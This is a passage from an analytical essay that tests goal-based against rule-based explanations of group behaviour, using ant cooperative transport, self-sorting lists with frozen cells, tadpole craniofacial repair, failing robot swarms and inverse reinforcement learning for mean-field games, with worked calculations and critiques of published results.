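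Dreyer and colleagues simulated the ants with the rules already described, in which newcomers pull towards the nest and followers align with the load's motion. The simulated groups performed much like the real ones. A load carried by a large group slides along a wall until it reaches an opening, because a few new ants cannot easily change its direction. Sometimes the load leaves the wall and hits it again elsewhere, which keeps it from going round in circles. Small groups wander more randomly and get stuck in dead ends.

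The researchers call this persistence a short-term collective memory. No ant needs to remember which way the load was going, because the arrangement of pullers and lifters preserves that information. If the followers at the front are pulling 88 per cent of the time and those at the back 12 per cent, the load was recently moving forwards and will probably keep doing so. Czaczkes (2025) calls the discovery of this memory extremely exciting in *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*, a comment on the experiment.

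One ant, seven ants and 80 ants all have the same goal of getting the load to the nest, so the goal cannot explain why their success differs. An agent-level model would need a separate list of abilities for each group size, including a memory for the largest. The component-level model derives the improvement with group size from one set of rules. A modeller could add "keeps its direction for a while" to the agent-level list, and the two models might then predict equally well, but the agent-level model would still not explain why this ability depends on group size, as the component-level model does.

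Adding people to a group had the opposite effect when they could not talk. Everyone in a silent group knew the goal, and the group had far more strength and at least as much knowledge as one person, so an agent-level model based on what individuals can do would have predicted too many successes. Force measurements show that a few people pulled first, their combined pull worked like a majority vote, and the rest quickly joined in. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* explains that people preferred going along with the group to following their own well-considered opinions, so the groups tried the most obvious moves first. Like the two agents that could settle on the worse of two joint choices, the members shared a goal but did not choose as one agent would.

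Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing a move before making it. According to the Weizmann Institute, they still did about as well as their average member would have done alone, and worse than their best member would have. One could test whether silent groups fail because they agree on obvious moves by giving them a puzzle in which the most obvious move is correct. If the explanation is right, they should do about as well as individuals on that puzzle.

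### Clearing the path ahead

Ants that are not carrying the load show the behaviour that looks most like planning. On gravelly ground, some of them remove small stones from the load's path before it arrives. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) replaced the gravel with beads 1.5 millimetres across and pinned a large piece of food in place so that it could not touch them. In 25 trials, the ants cleared 292 beads. They mostly took beads that lay about 4 centimetres from the food on the side facing the nest and dropped them about 5 centimetres away, which left a clearer path to the nest.

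Clearing beads from the path helps the group move a large load, but it does little for the ants that do the clearing, which can walk among the beads. In a corridor 3 centimetres long, a large load took a median of 12.8 seconds to pass when the corridor was empty (14 trials) and 182.3 seconds when it was full of beads that the ants first had to remove (18 trials). For ants carrying crumbs, the beads raised the median only from one second to two. The ants cleared beads mainly when it would help, removing 259 in four trials with a large piece of food but only 12 in six trials with a pile of crumbs of the same food.

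An agent-level model with the goal "the load at the nest" predicts all of this, including the difference between large food and crumbs. But the ants that clear the beads do not need to know about the load. In one trial that the researchers followed in detail, only eight of the 18 ants that cleared beads had touched the food. To find the trigger, the researchers examined 155 encounters between an ant and a bead. The person looking for scent marks did not know which beads the ants later removed. In 70 of the 72 encounters that ended in clearing, another ant had left a mark within 2 centimetres during the previous two seconds. How many other ants an ant had just met made no detectable difference.

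This suggests that individual ants follow a simple rule: an ant that meets a bead beside a fresh mark may carry the bead away. The rule explains why ants clear beads near large food, since 77 per cent of ants returning from it left marks, compared with 24 per cent of those returning from crumbs. It also explains why they clear the way to the nest, where the marks lie. About a quarter of the ants that cleared one bead went on to clear more, including one that cleared 64 in a row. These later removals depended much less on fresh marks, so the full rule must include a lasting change in the ant's behaviour.

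The goal and the rule make different predictions when there are many scent marks but no large load. The researchers created this situation with tuna oil, which attracted many ants and led almost 90 per cent of those that reached it to leave marks. The ants cleared many beads even though there was nothing to carry and no path to clear, as the rule predicts but the goal does not. A modeller could keep the goal model by adding that the colony detects large loads only through scent marks and had mistaken the oil for one. But ants had been at the oil and found nothing to carry, so the modeller would also have to add that the colony can't use what those ants detected. That would copy the ants' rule into the list of abilities, just as a modeller could have copied the robots' program.

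Fonio and colleagues conclude that individual ants do not represent the purpose of clearing, and that the goal-directedness of clearing emerges at the level of the group. Their results support the first claim well. On the second, the goal summarizes well when and where ants clear under ordinary conditions, but the rule also predicts when they clear uselessly. The tuna oil changed the ants' food and numbers as well as their marks, so it is not a perfect test of the rule. A better test would be to lay artificial marks to one side of a large load's route. The rule predicts that ants will clear beads beside those marks, where the load will never pass, whereas the goal predicts that they will clear only the route.

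## Is the goal still reached when some of the parts fail?

The ant experiments put an obstacle in the group's way but left its members intact. An experimenter can also damage the members. If the group still reaches the same end state, this looks like evidence that it has a goal. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) makes this case for lists of numbers that sort themselves. The list represents an embryo whose organs must end up in order from head to tail. The list's rules are fully known, so one can calculate what it will do without mentioning a goal.

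### A list that sorts itself

Zhang and colleagues gave each of 100 numbers, which they call cells, its own copy of a sorting rule, whereas an ordinary sorting program controls the whole list. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, a cell moves left past a larger neighbour, but only once all the cells to its left are in order. In selection sort, each cell has a target position, at first the far left. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger, and otherwise its target shifts one place to the right. All three rules sort an undamaged list completely.

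The researchers then froze one, two or three cells. A "movable" frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it, while an "immovable" one stays where it is. They counted errors, meaning cells smaller than the cell immediately to their left. A list in random order has 49.5 errors on average, because each of its 99 neighbouring pairs has a 50% chance of being in the wrong order. With bubble sort and one immovable cell, the list finished with an average of 1.91 errors over 100 runs.

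### Calculating the errors from the rule

Zhang and colleagues do not derive this number, but it follows from the bubble-sort rule if the immovable frozen cell's position is random. Suppose it is in position *p*. The other cells swap only with their immediate neighbours, so none can get past it. The *p* − 1 cells on its left sort themselves, and so do the 100 − *p* cells on its right. The only adjacent pairs that can still be in the wrong order are the two that include the frozen cell.

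The pair on the left is in order only if the frozen cell is larger than every cell to its left. In a random list, each of the first *p* cells is equally likely to be the largest of them, so this has probability 1/*p*, and an error has probability 1 − 1/*p*. The same reasoning applies on the right. Averaging over all 100 positions gives

expected errors = 2(1 − *H*/100), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19,

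which is about 1.90. With more frozen cells, one applies the same argument to each stretch between them. The only addition is that two frozen cells that happen to be side by side are in the wrong order half the time.

With one movable frozen cell, every neighbouring pair contains a working cell that can start the swap, so the list sorts completely. But two frozen cells can never swap with each other, and swaps with other cells do not change which of them is further left. In half of all random lists, the larger one starts on the left, and the other cells sort around them until the two sit side by side in the wrong order. Three frozen cells form two such pairs, so they cause one error on average and never more than two.

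| Frozen cells | Immovable, calculated | Immovable, reported | Movable, calculated | Movable, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 1 | 2.64 |

For immovable cells, the differences are no larger than chance would produce in 100 runs. For movable cells, the reported average of 2.64 is higher than the maximum possible under the published rule. Perhaps some runs stopped before the list had settled, or the program differed from its description.

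An agent-level model given the goal "the list is in order" and no information about the cells' abilities predicts a fully sorted list, which happens in about two runs in 10,000 when a random cell is immovable. The modeller should therefore add that cells swap only with their neighbours and that the frozen cell cannot move. The best arrangement the group can then reach has each side of the frozen cell sorted, so the agent-level model also predicts 1.90 errors. The two models tie for the same reason they tied in the case of the robots' box behind a wall with no gap.

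Insertion sort could distinguish the published rule's predictions from the goal's. If an immovable cell is smaller than some cell to its left, the cells on its right should wait forever for the left side to be in order, although nothing blocks them from swapping. With one immovable cell, the rule therefore predicts more than 20 errors on average, and the goal predicts at most two. Zhang and colleagues report that bubble sort had the most errors of the three algorithms in this condition, so insertion sort must have had fewer than bubble sort's 1.91. This result fits the goal's prediction and not the rule's. The program can do only what its code specifies, however, so the code probably let cells ignore an immovable cell when checking the order. Readers could check this, since the code is public.

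How well selection sort tolerates frozen cells depends on whether those cells can be moved. When they can't, the other cells can jump past them and fill the remaining places in order, which leaves about one error per frozen cell. The reported averages are 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 errors for one, two and three frozen cells, the lowest of the three algorithms. When the frozen cells can be moved, selection sort has the highest averages, at 2.24, 4.36 and 13.24. The goal is the same in all these runs, so it can't explain why the ranking reverses.

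### How a disordered list can have two errors

The error count also makes the damaged lists look more orderly than they are. Consider seven cells with an immovable 4 in the middle and all the large numbers on its left. After each side has sorted itself, the list is

5 6 7 4 1 2 3.

This list has only two errors (4 after 7, and 1 after 4), although every large number is on the wrong side. The nearly sorted list 2 1 3 4 5 7 6 also has two.

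Counting inversions distinguishes these lists. An inversion is any pair of cells in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The first list has 15 inversions out of a possible 21, and the second has two. A random list of 100 cells has 2,475 inversions on average. If a cell near the middle is immovable, bubble sort removes only about half of these inversions, while the error count falls from 49.5 to about two. Someone who used only the error count would conclude that the list had almost reached its goal, even though about half of its inversions remained.

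### Does backtracking need a goal?

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on a second result. William James, the psychologist, used the example of magnets separated by a piece of wood, which press against it and never go round. An intelligent system can move away from its goal for a while in order to reach it later, and the researchers call this delayed gratification. To look for it, they tracked "sortedness", the percentage of cells in the right order relative to their left neighbour. Whenever sortedness fell and then rose again, they calculated

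(rise − fall)/fall.

For bubble sort, the average was 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system that merely wandered would not backtrack more when more cells were frozen. They stress that no rule specifies what a cell should do about a frozen neighbour or checks whether the list is becoming more orderly. They also say that there is "no magic" and that everything follows from the rules, but they think describing such systems in terms of goals may still help people predict their behaviour.

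But bubble sort backtracks on this measure even in an undamaged list. Take the list 2 4 1 3, in which only one neighbouring pair, 4 and 1, is in the wrong order. Swapping them gives 2 1 4 3, which has two such pairs, so sortedness has fallen. Two more swaps give 1 2 3 4. Every swap was a direct step towards the sorted list, lowering the number of inversions (pairs in the wrong order, neighbouring or not) from three to two, one and zero. *Tight Bounds for Distance-Unbiased Sorting* (2026) and *A Randomised Approach to Distributed Sorting* (2025) both prove that swapping any pair in the wrong order lowers the number of inversions. Bubble sort therefore never backtracks when progress is measured by inversions, however many cells are frozen.

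The rule also can't produce a detour in response to damage, because a bubble-sort cell responds only to its neighbours' values and can't detect whether they are frozen. Freezing a cell removes some possible swaps and adds none, so every swap in a damaged list is one that the same cells could have made in an undamaged list. Removing swaps can change the order in which the others happen, which could alter the average rise and fall in sortedness. The index is also a ratio, so it can increase because the falls became smaller, without the list moving backwards more often. Nobody has yet derived the increase from 0.24 to 0.37, as one can derive the error counts, but the increase doesn't require the list to respond to the damage. Selection sort, whose cells do jump past frozen ones, is the algorithm in which the index showed no clear trend.

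Much of the remaining robustness comes from redundancy. Under bubble sort, either member of a pair can start a swap, so the sort still finishes if a single cell can no longer start one. *Beyond efficiency* (2024) considers a different fault, in which the component that compares two playing cards gives a random answer 10 per cent of the time. It attributes bubble sort's robustness to its repeated comparisons, which are unnecessary when everything works.

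### Mixed lists and the critics

The researchers also mixed cells that followed two different algorithms, half using each, and the lists still sorted completely. When the two groups sorted in opposite directions, the lists started at about 50 per cent sortedness and settled at 42.5, 73.7 or 38.3 per cent, depending on which algorithms were combined. No single goal for the list predicts these three values.

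In the mixed lists that did sort, cells with the same rule tended to cluster during sorting. In lists that mixed bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours with the same rule peaked at 72 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in a control where both labels stood for the same rule. Levin has presented this clustering as a surprising ability that nobody programmed. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest a simpler explanation, that cells with the faster rule reach their places first.

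Criticism of the sorting work has mostly been informal. In the podcast episode *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, Hall (2026) disputes that the algorithms' behaviour is surprising. The episode prompted a forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, which argues that giving each number its own rule creates a new system, so any new behaviour is not a discovery about the classical algorithm. The post adds that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair objection to the novelty of the clustering, but it does not address the frozen cells, and it does not fully apply to the backtracking, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the centrally controlled versions.

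Bourrat and Barron (2026) make a more general criticism in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They accept that goals can be a useful shorthand and a source of hypotheses, even for things that have no goals, as when a textbook says that the heart is for pumping blood. However, the shorthand may fail outside the conditions in which it was useful, and people may start to take it literally. To test whether a biological entity is even a candidate for having goals, they propose imagining it moved to a random place within its normal environment and asking whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms and many insect colonies pass. Tissues and organs generally fail, because they survive only when correctly connected to the rest of the body.

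### Tadpoles that repair their faces

The best-known biological example behind the sorting model comes from the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In 2012, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin disrupted a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes in the embryos, and the tadpoles developed a wide range of facial defects. Some of these defects later disappeared. *Bioelectric networks* explains that the organs move by new paths and over different distances, "as needed", to form a normal frog face. This is equifinality, as in Driesch's sea urchins, and it refutes a model in which each organ moves a fixed distance in a fixed direction. However, a stronger rival model, in which cells respond to their current neighbours as the cells in the sorting lists do, could also produce a normal face from many starting points.

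Later work has found defects that tadpoles do not repair. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed embryos to one of two drugs and measured the same facial features at an early and a later stage. Tadpoles exposed to thioridazine largely recovered. Their mouths and eyes returned to normal proportions, but parts of the lower jaw remained slightly too narrow. In tadpoles exposed to ivermectin, the defects persisted or grew worse, and one measure of the lower jaw worsened in every animal.

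At the early stage, the angle of a large cartilage in the face was abnormal to a similar degree in tadpoles given thioridazine and those given ivermectin. By the later stage, it was normal in the thioridazine group and more abnormal in the ivermectin group. The goal "a normal face" predicts recovery in both groups, so predicting the difference requires knowing what the drugs did to the tissues. Genes involved in tissue remodelling became more active in the recovering tadpoles, one of them strongly. The thioridazine group also had extra nerve branches, while the ivermectin group had missing nerves.

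The goal model could still be right if ivermectin removed the tadpole's ability to detect the defect. The nerve measurements offer some independent support for this, but the ivermectin tadpoles regained some of their facial nerves and their faces still did not recover. The comparison is also imperfect because the drugs act on different targets and may affect different tissues, and each facial measurement came from one experiment with 24 to 30 animals per group. Jones and colleagues write that the mechanism of repair is not well understood. Nobody can yet predict, from either a goal or a model of the cells, which new defects a tadpole will repair.

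### Robots with dead motors

Robot swarms allow a cleaner test, because engineers know the robots' rules and can choose which component fails. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini observed that researchers often call swarms robust with little supporting analysis. According to the 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, they attributed their own swarm's robustness to simple, highly redundant robots working in parallel. They also found that a partly failed robot caused more trouble than a completely failed one.

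Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested whether a group of ten small robots still reaches an infrared beacon when some of them fail. Each robot can detect whether the beacon's light reaches it or another robot is in the way, but not which direction the beacon is in. Lit robots keep slightly further from their neighbours than shaded ones do. A robot that has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turns towards the centre of the group, which it estimates from the other robots' infrared signals. These rules make the group drift towards the beacon as long as at least five robots are working.

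The researchers switched off one or two robots completely, or disabled only their motors, and measured how long the rest of the group took to leave the failed robots behind. This would take 328 seconds if the failure had no effect on the group's movement.

| Failure | Average time to leave failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| One robot, complete | 387 s |
| Two robots, complete | 453 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
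| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s |

In the last condition, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind in those six. The swarm always recovered when two robots failed completely.

An agent-level model with the goal "the group at the beacon" gives no reason to expect this difference. Eight mobile robots remain in both conditions, and five are enough. If anything, a robot with working sensors and signals should be more useful than a dead one. The component-level model does predict the difference. A completely dead robot is just an obstacle, but one with dead motors keeps sending the infrared signal that the others use to locate the group. Its neighbours keep turning back towards it, which anchors the group. Like the frozen critic, it does harm because working parts still respond to it.

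Changing the goal to "reach the beacon together" would explain why the group waits, but not why it leaves completely dead robots behind with little delay. To explain that, the modeller would have to add that only robots that are still signalling count as members, which restates the robots' rule.

### When extra robots make a swarm less reliable

If any one robot could do the job alone, adding robots would always help. With each robot failing independently with probability *p*, all *N* would fail with probability *p*ᴺ, so three robots that each fail 20 per cent of the time would leave at least one working 99.2 per cent of the time. The beacon task is different because it needs several robots at once. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore calculated the probability that at least *k* of *N* robots are still working after time *t*:

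*R* = Σᵢ C(*N*, *i*) *s*ⁱ(1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with *s* = e^(−*t*/*M*),

where the sum runs from *i* = *k* to *N*, C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*, and *M* is the average time before a robot fails. They set *M* to eight hours, a figure from a study of other robots.

The relevant time *t* is how long the swarm takes to escape a failed robot. A larger swarm is wider, with a diameter proportional to √*N*, and slower, with a speed proportional to 1/√*N*, so its escape time is proportional to *N*. Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape one with dead motors, so the model uses 87.9 seconds per robot. Based on the trials with two such failures, Bjerknes and Winfield also assumed that a swarm can recover only if at least 90 per cent of its robots work.

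For ten robots, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.97. For 40 robots, an escape takes 59 minutes, and on average 11.5 per cent of the robots fail in that time, just over the 10 per cent limit. The reliability falls to about 0.5. For 100 robots, the reliability is below 0.001. The swarm is 90 per cent reliable at about 20 robots, or at about 70 if each robot lasts three times as long.

Bjerknes and Winfield's model predicts that larger swarms are less reliable, whereas redundancy alone, or a goal model that credits a larger group with greater abilities, would suggest the opposite. However, they ran trials with only ten robots. The prediction for 40 depends on the 90 per cent limit holding at that size, on the swarm staying roughly circular and on every failure being of the worst kind. They acknowledge that the true reliability may be somewhat higher or lower, but consider it certain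 that a large enough swarm of this type will stop working. Trials with 20 and 40 robots would test the model much more severely, because its parameters come from the trials with ten.

### Swarms designed to cope with failure

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need a way to detect and deal with faulty members, like an immune system. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) also argues that swarms need active fault tolerance, and points out that many faults develop gradually. Its method deals with faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, it did as well as or better than a method that waits for a fault to appear.

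Other recent swarms reorganise after losing robots. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), a coordinated group of real robots replaced a failed member. When several robots failed and no replacements were available, the rest reorganised and continued the mission. The researchers also simulated heavy losses in a swarm of 65 robots, and 30-second failures of vision or communication across a whole swarm. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) tested robot failures in foraging, moving through a narrow corridor, and search and rescue. In the rescue task, the remaining robots redistributed the work of searching, relaying messages and responding. The paper describes these tests as representative and does not claim to guarantee worst-case performance.

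An agent-level model predicts these successes more simply than a model of every robot's rules. But the designers gave the robots rules for reassigning roles, so a component-level model that includes those rules also predicts that the mission will continue. To tell the two models apart, the experimenter needs a fault that the rules handle badly, as with the box-pushing robots. The beacon swarm's dead motors are an example. A member that keeps sending misleading signals makes a better test than one that stops signaling, and teams of language models can have both kinds of faulty member.

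The timing of a failure also matters. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) simulated agents that arrange themselves into a regular lattice, and found that freezing some agents after the lattice had formed did not affect its quality. We would expect this from any rule that keeps a finished lattice in place, because the frozen agents are already where they should be. Freezing the same agents halfway through would be a much harder test of whether the group can still reach its goal, because the others would have to build the lattice around them.

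## Does a goal inferred in one environment predict the group in another?

In the tests above, the modeller proposed a goal, such as "the load at the nest", and checked whether the group still reached it after a change. A modeller can instead infer the goal from a group's behaviour in one environment and use it to predict what the group will do in another. One use of such inference, listed in Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called a reward function a more robust and transferable definition of a task than a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation).

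### Why a goal should transfer better than a record of actions

Suppose a commuter turns left outside her house every morning and crosses a bridge to her office. A record of her actions predicts another left turn tomorrow. If the council closes the bridge, the record can't be used to predict her route, because she has never faced a closed bridge. But the goal "reach the office quickly", combined with a map of the open roads, still predicts a route.

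However, the inferred reward has to be the right one, because rewards that fit the same behaviour can lead to different predictions once the environment changes. Suppose a left turn leads to the bridge route, which takes 10 minutes, and a right turn leads to a tunnel route, which takes 15. A reward of −1 a minute explains why the commuter turns left. A reward that also adds 8 points for turning left and deducts 8 on the bridge explains it equally well, because the extra points cancel and the totals are still −10 for the bridge and −15 for the tunnel.

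Roadworks then change the routes so that the left turn leads to the tunnel and the right turn leads to the bridge. With the simple reward, turning right is now better, since it is worth −10 and turning left is worth −15. With the altered reward, turning left is worth 8 − 15 = −7 and turning right is worth −10 − 8 = −18, so the model wrongly predicts that she will drive to the tunnel.

*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a general version of this problem, called reward shaping. For any function *h*, adding *h*(next place) − *h*(present place) to the reward for every step preserves the ranking of routes between the same two places, because the values of *h* cancel except at the start and end. In the example, *h* is 8 at the bridge and zero elsewhere. The altered reward fails because it gives the 8 points for turning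 left instead of for arriving at the bridge. The paper's method reduces such errors by learning *h* separately from the rest of the reward.

### Two roads and two explanations

For a group, the modeller also has to decide whose reward to infer. Suppose many drivers travel between the same two towns on two identical roads, and the travel time on each road equals the share of drivers using it. If a share *x* takes the first road, the average time is

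*x*² + (1 − *x*)²,

which is lowest at *x* = ½. An agent-level model with the goal "the population minimises total travel time" therefore predicts an even split. A component-level model in which each driver minimises their own time predicts the same, since drivers switch roads until *x* = 1 − *x*. The average time is 0.5 in both models, and no amount of data from these roads can separate them.

Now replace the second road with one that always takes 1, however many drivers use it. The average time becomes

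*x*² + (1 − *x*),

which is again lowest at *x* = ½, where it is 0.75. But a driver on the fixed road can save time by switching whenever *x* is less than 1. The component-level model predicts that everyone will end up on the variable road, with an average time of 1.

| Time on the second road | Population minimises total time | Each driver minimises own time |
|---|---|---|
| The share of drivers using it | 50% on first road, average 0.50 | 50% on first road, average 0.50 |
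| Twice that share | 67% on first road, average 0.67 | 67% on first road, average 0.67 |
| Always 1 | 50% on first road, average 0.75 | 100% on first road, average 1.00 |

Making the second road twice as slow would change the traffic, but the models would predict the same change. When each road's time is proportional to its traffic, an extra driver delays the others by a total equal to that driver's own travel time. Adding this delay to the driver's own time doubles the total for both roads and leaves the choice between them unchanged. The fixed road is different because an extra driver there delays nobody. At an even split, a driver who moves to the variable road saves half a unit of time and delays the other drivers by half a unit in total. The driver would make this move, even though a planner would be indifferent to it.

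If all the drivers do take the variable road, this refutes the goal of least total time, but another goal for the group would still fit. Selfish drivers behave as if they were jointly minimising

*x*²/2 + (1 − *x*)

on the new roads, which is lowest when *x* = 1. The corresponding quantity for the identical roads, *x*²/2 + (1 − *x*)²/2, is lowest at an even split. It is what the total travel time would be if each driver suffered only the delay caused by drivers who had joined the road earlier. An agent-level model with this odd goal passes the transfer test. However, the modeller has to build the goal from the drivers' individual incentives, and for some groups no such quantity exists. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every choice loses to another, so players who keep switching to the better choice go round in circles.

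### When one decision-maker can stand for a population

Mean-field games are a standard way to model large populations of identical members. Each member responds to the distribution of the population, such as the share of drivers on each road, rather than to other members individually. In 2018, Jiachen Yang and colleagues proposed treating the whole population in such a game as one decision-maker that sees the distribution, chooses one rule for everybody and receives the population's average reward. Researchers can then infer the reward with methods designed for a single agent.

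Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this reduction is valid only when the members are fully cooperative, meaning that each of them pursues the population's average reward. Otherwise, the controller's best choice may differ from what the members do. Let *m*(π) be the distribution that results when everyone follows rule π, and let *J*(*m*, π) be the expected reward of a member who follows π in a population with distribution *m*. A rule π\* is a social optimum if

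*J*(*m*(π\*), π\*) ≥ *J*(*m*(π), π) for every rule π,

and it is a Nash equilibrium if

*J*(*m*(π\*), π\*) ≥ *J*(*m*(π\*), π) for every rule π.

The controller's problem and the individual's differ only in the distribution on the right-hand side. The controller compares rules assuming everyone will change together, so the distribution changes too. An individual considers changing alone, which has a negligible effect on the distribution. On the new roads, an even split is the social optimum and everyone taking the variable road is the Nash equilibrium.

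Chen and colleagues also say that if there is only one Nash equilibrium, it is the social optimum. The new roads are a counterexample, because their only equilibrium has an average time of 1, while an even split averages 0.75. A unique equilibrium is therefore not enough to justify treating the population as one decision-maker.

A modeller who makes this mistake can infer a false reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Suppose the modeller sees everyone on the variable road and assumes that the population is minimising its total travel time. To explain why nobody uses the fixed road, the modeller adds a penalty *d* for using it. The population would then minimise *x*² + (1 + *d*)(1 − *x*), and everyone would take the variable road only if *d* were at least 1. The modeller sets *d* to 1 and concludes that drivers dislike the fixed road as much as an extra unit of travel time. If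 engineers later cut the fixed road's time to 0.5, this model predicts that 75 per cent of drivers will stay on the variable road, whereas selfish drivers with no such dislike would split evenly.

A toll could make the one-agent model correct. If drivers on the variable road paid a toll equal in value to the delay they cause others, selfish drivers would split evenly between the roads, much as the payments in the voting experiment made a country's citizens act like one agent. A goal inferred while the toll was in force would stop predicting traffic once the toll was removed, unless the modeller also knew how individual drivers respond to tolls.

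### Tests under changed conditions

Chen and colleagues compared their individual-level method with a population-level method, which infers the population's average reward. They tested both on five simulated tasks with 100 agents each, and changed the environment in each task. In the investment task, firms pay to improve their products, and the change raised the average quality at which further improvement becomes harder. In the malware task, agents deteriorate unless they give up some reward to be reset, and the change made them deteriorate faster. In the virus task, agents either go out or keep their distance, and the change made infection less likely. In rock-paper-scissors and in a game about avoiding the more crowded side, the change made a fifth of moves lead to a random result.

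The researchers generated behaviour from a known reward and used each method to infer a reward from it. They then changed the environment and compared the behaviour implied by the true and inferred rewards. The errors below are the extra log loss from predicting the true reward's behaviour with the inferred reward's, summed over every step and every possible state of an agent.

| Task | States per agent | Members cooperate? | Individual-level error | Population-level error |
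|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 10 | No | 0.305 | 1.130 |
| Malware | 10 | No | 0.411 | 1.466 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 3 | No | 7.089 | 7.550 |
| Virus | 2 | Yes | 1.544 | 1.892 |
| Left or right | 3 | Yes | 0.683 | 0.734 |

The population-level error was more than three times as large in the investment and malware tasks, as expected from the theory. But in rock-paper-scissors, where the members also do not cooperate, the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. The two tasks with large gaps are also the two with ten states, so the population-level method may have performed worse because the problems were larger. It also had less data to learn from, since ten runs of 100 agents provide 1,000 individual histories but only ten histories of the whole population.

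Running the same task with and without cooperation would help separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues did this in a simulated battle between two groups of 64 agents, where each agent received either its own reward or its group's average. The individual-level method was more accurate when the agents had their own rewards, and it needed fewer runs in both versions. This supports their theory, but they did not change the environment after inferring the rewards.

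The changed-environment tests also did not measure how well each method predicts a non-cooperative group. For all five tasks, the researchers compared the social optimum under the true reward with the social optimum under the inferred one. This comparison measures how accurately each method recovered the reward, which is only part of predicting the group. On the roads, it would mean checking whether an inferred reward leads to an even split, which selfish drivers would not choose.

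The practical differences were also small. In the investment task, behaviour based on the individual-level reward did 1.4 per cent worse than the true optimum, and behaviour based on the population-level reward did 2.5 per cent worse. In both cooperative tasks, the population-level reward led to slightly better results than the individual-level reward. Replacing the road makes selfish and cooperative behaviour diverge, but none of these changes was designed to do so.

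The companion paper on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning came closer to a transfer test of a non-cooperative population. It recalculated the equilibrium after the change, in tasks where agents sometimes choose worse actions. The paper's new individual-level method had the lowest error in all five tasks. In the investment task, its error was 0.24, compared with 0.78 for the older individual-level method and 1.06 for the population-level method. But the older individual-level method, which assumes that agents never make mistakes, had higher errors than the population-level method in rock-paper-scissors (6.56 against 6.47) and in the left-or-right task (0.71 against 0.62).

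Even this test supplied much of the answer, because the researchers gave each method the true distribution of the population in the new environment and had it predict what one member would do. In the traffic example, this is like giving a model the number of drivers who will take each road and having it predict which road one more driver will take. A full transfer test would also require the model to predict the number of drivers on each road.

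The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because at least one of the published tables probably contains a copying error. The average rewards that Chen and colleagues report for optimal behaviour in the five changed environments reappear, rounded, in the companion paper as results for unchanged environments. Three of the population-level method's results also reappear there under the new method's name. The mathematical result does not depend on the sizes of the gaps.

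### Later work on inferring rewards in populations

Research since 2022 has mostly extended the kinds of reward that individual-level methods can infer. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that every recorded population has the same aims. Its method infers a hidden type for each recorded history along with the reward. In three simulated tasks, it reproduced the original behaviour more closely than two methods that ignored these types, and the population-level method did worst.

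They also applied the method to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York. They estimated that a new pricing scheme would raise average profit by 2.8 per cent, or about 13 cents a ride, while serving 0.4 per cent fewer passengers, if drivers responded as their model predicts. This is a prediction about a changed environment, but nobody introduced the prices to see how real drivers would respond. A trial in a few districts could test the inferred preferences directly.

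*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) allowed rewards to depend on circumstances in more complicated ways. In simulations of drivers whose route preferences reverse in different states, its method's error in recovering their behaviour was less than a tenth of that of a model that only adds up fixed features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to members who care about their long-run average reward. The inferred behaviour closely matched the original in simulations of malware and consumer choice. Transfer requires such a close match, but the two roads show that a close match does not guarantee transfer.

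Real populations may fall somewhere between selfishness and full cooperation. Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, infer where a population lies on this scale. We can add a similar scale to the traffic example by supposing that each driver counts a fraction *a* of the delay they cause others. On the new roads, drivers then join the variable road until

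*x* + *ax* = 1, so *x* = 1/(1 + *a*).

Everyone takes the variable road when *a* is 0, about 91 per cent take it when *a* is 0.1, and half take it when *a* is 1. On the two identical roads, every value of *a* gives an even split, so their traffic contains no information about altruism.

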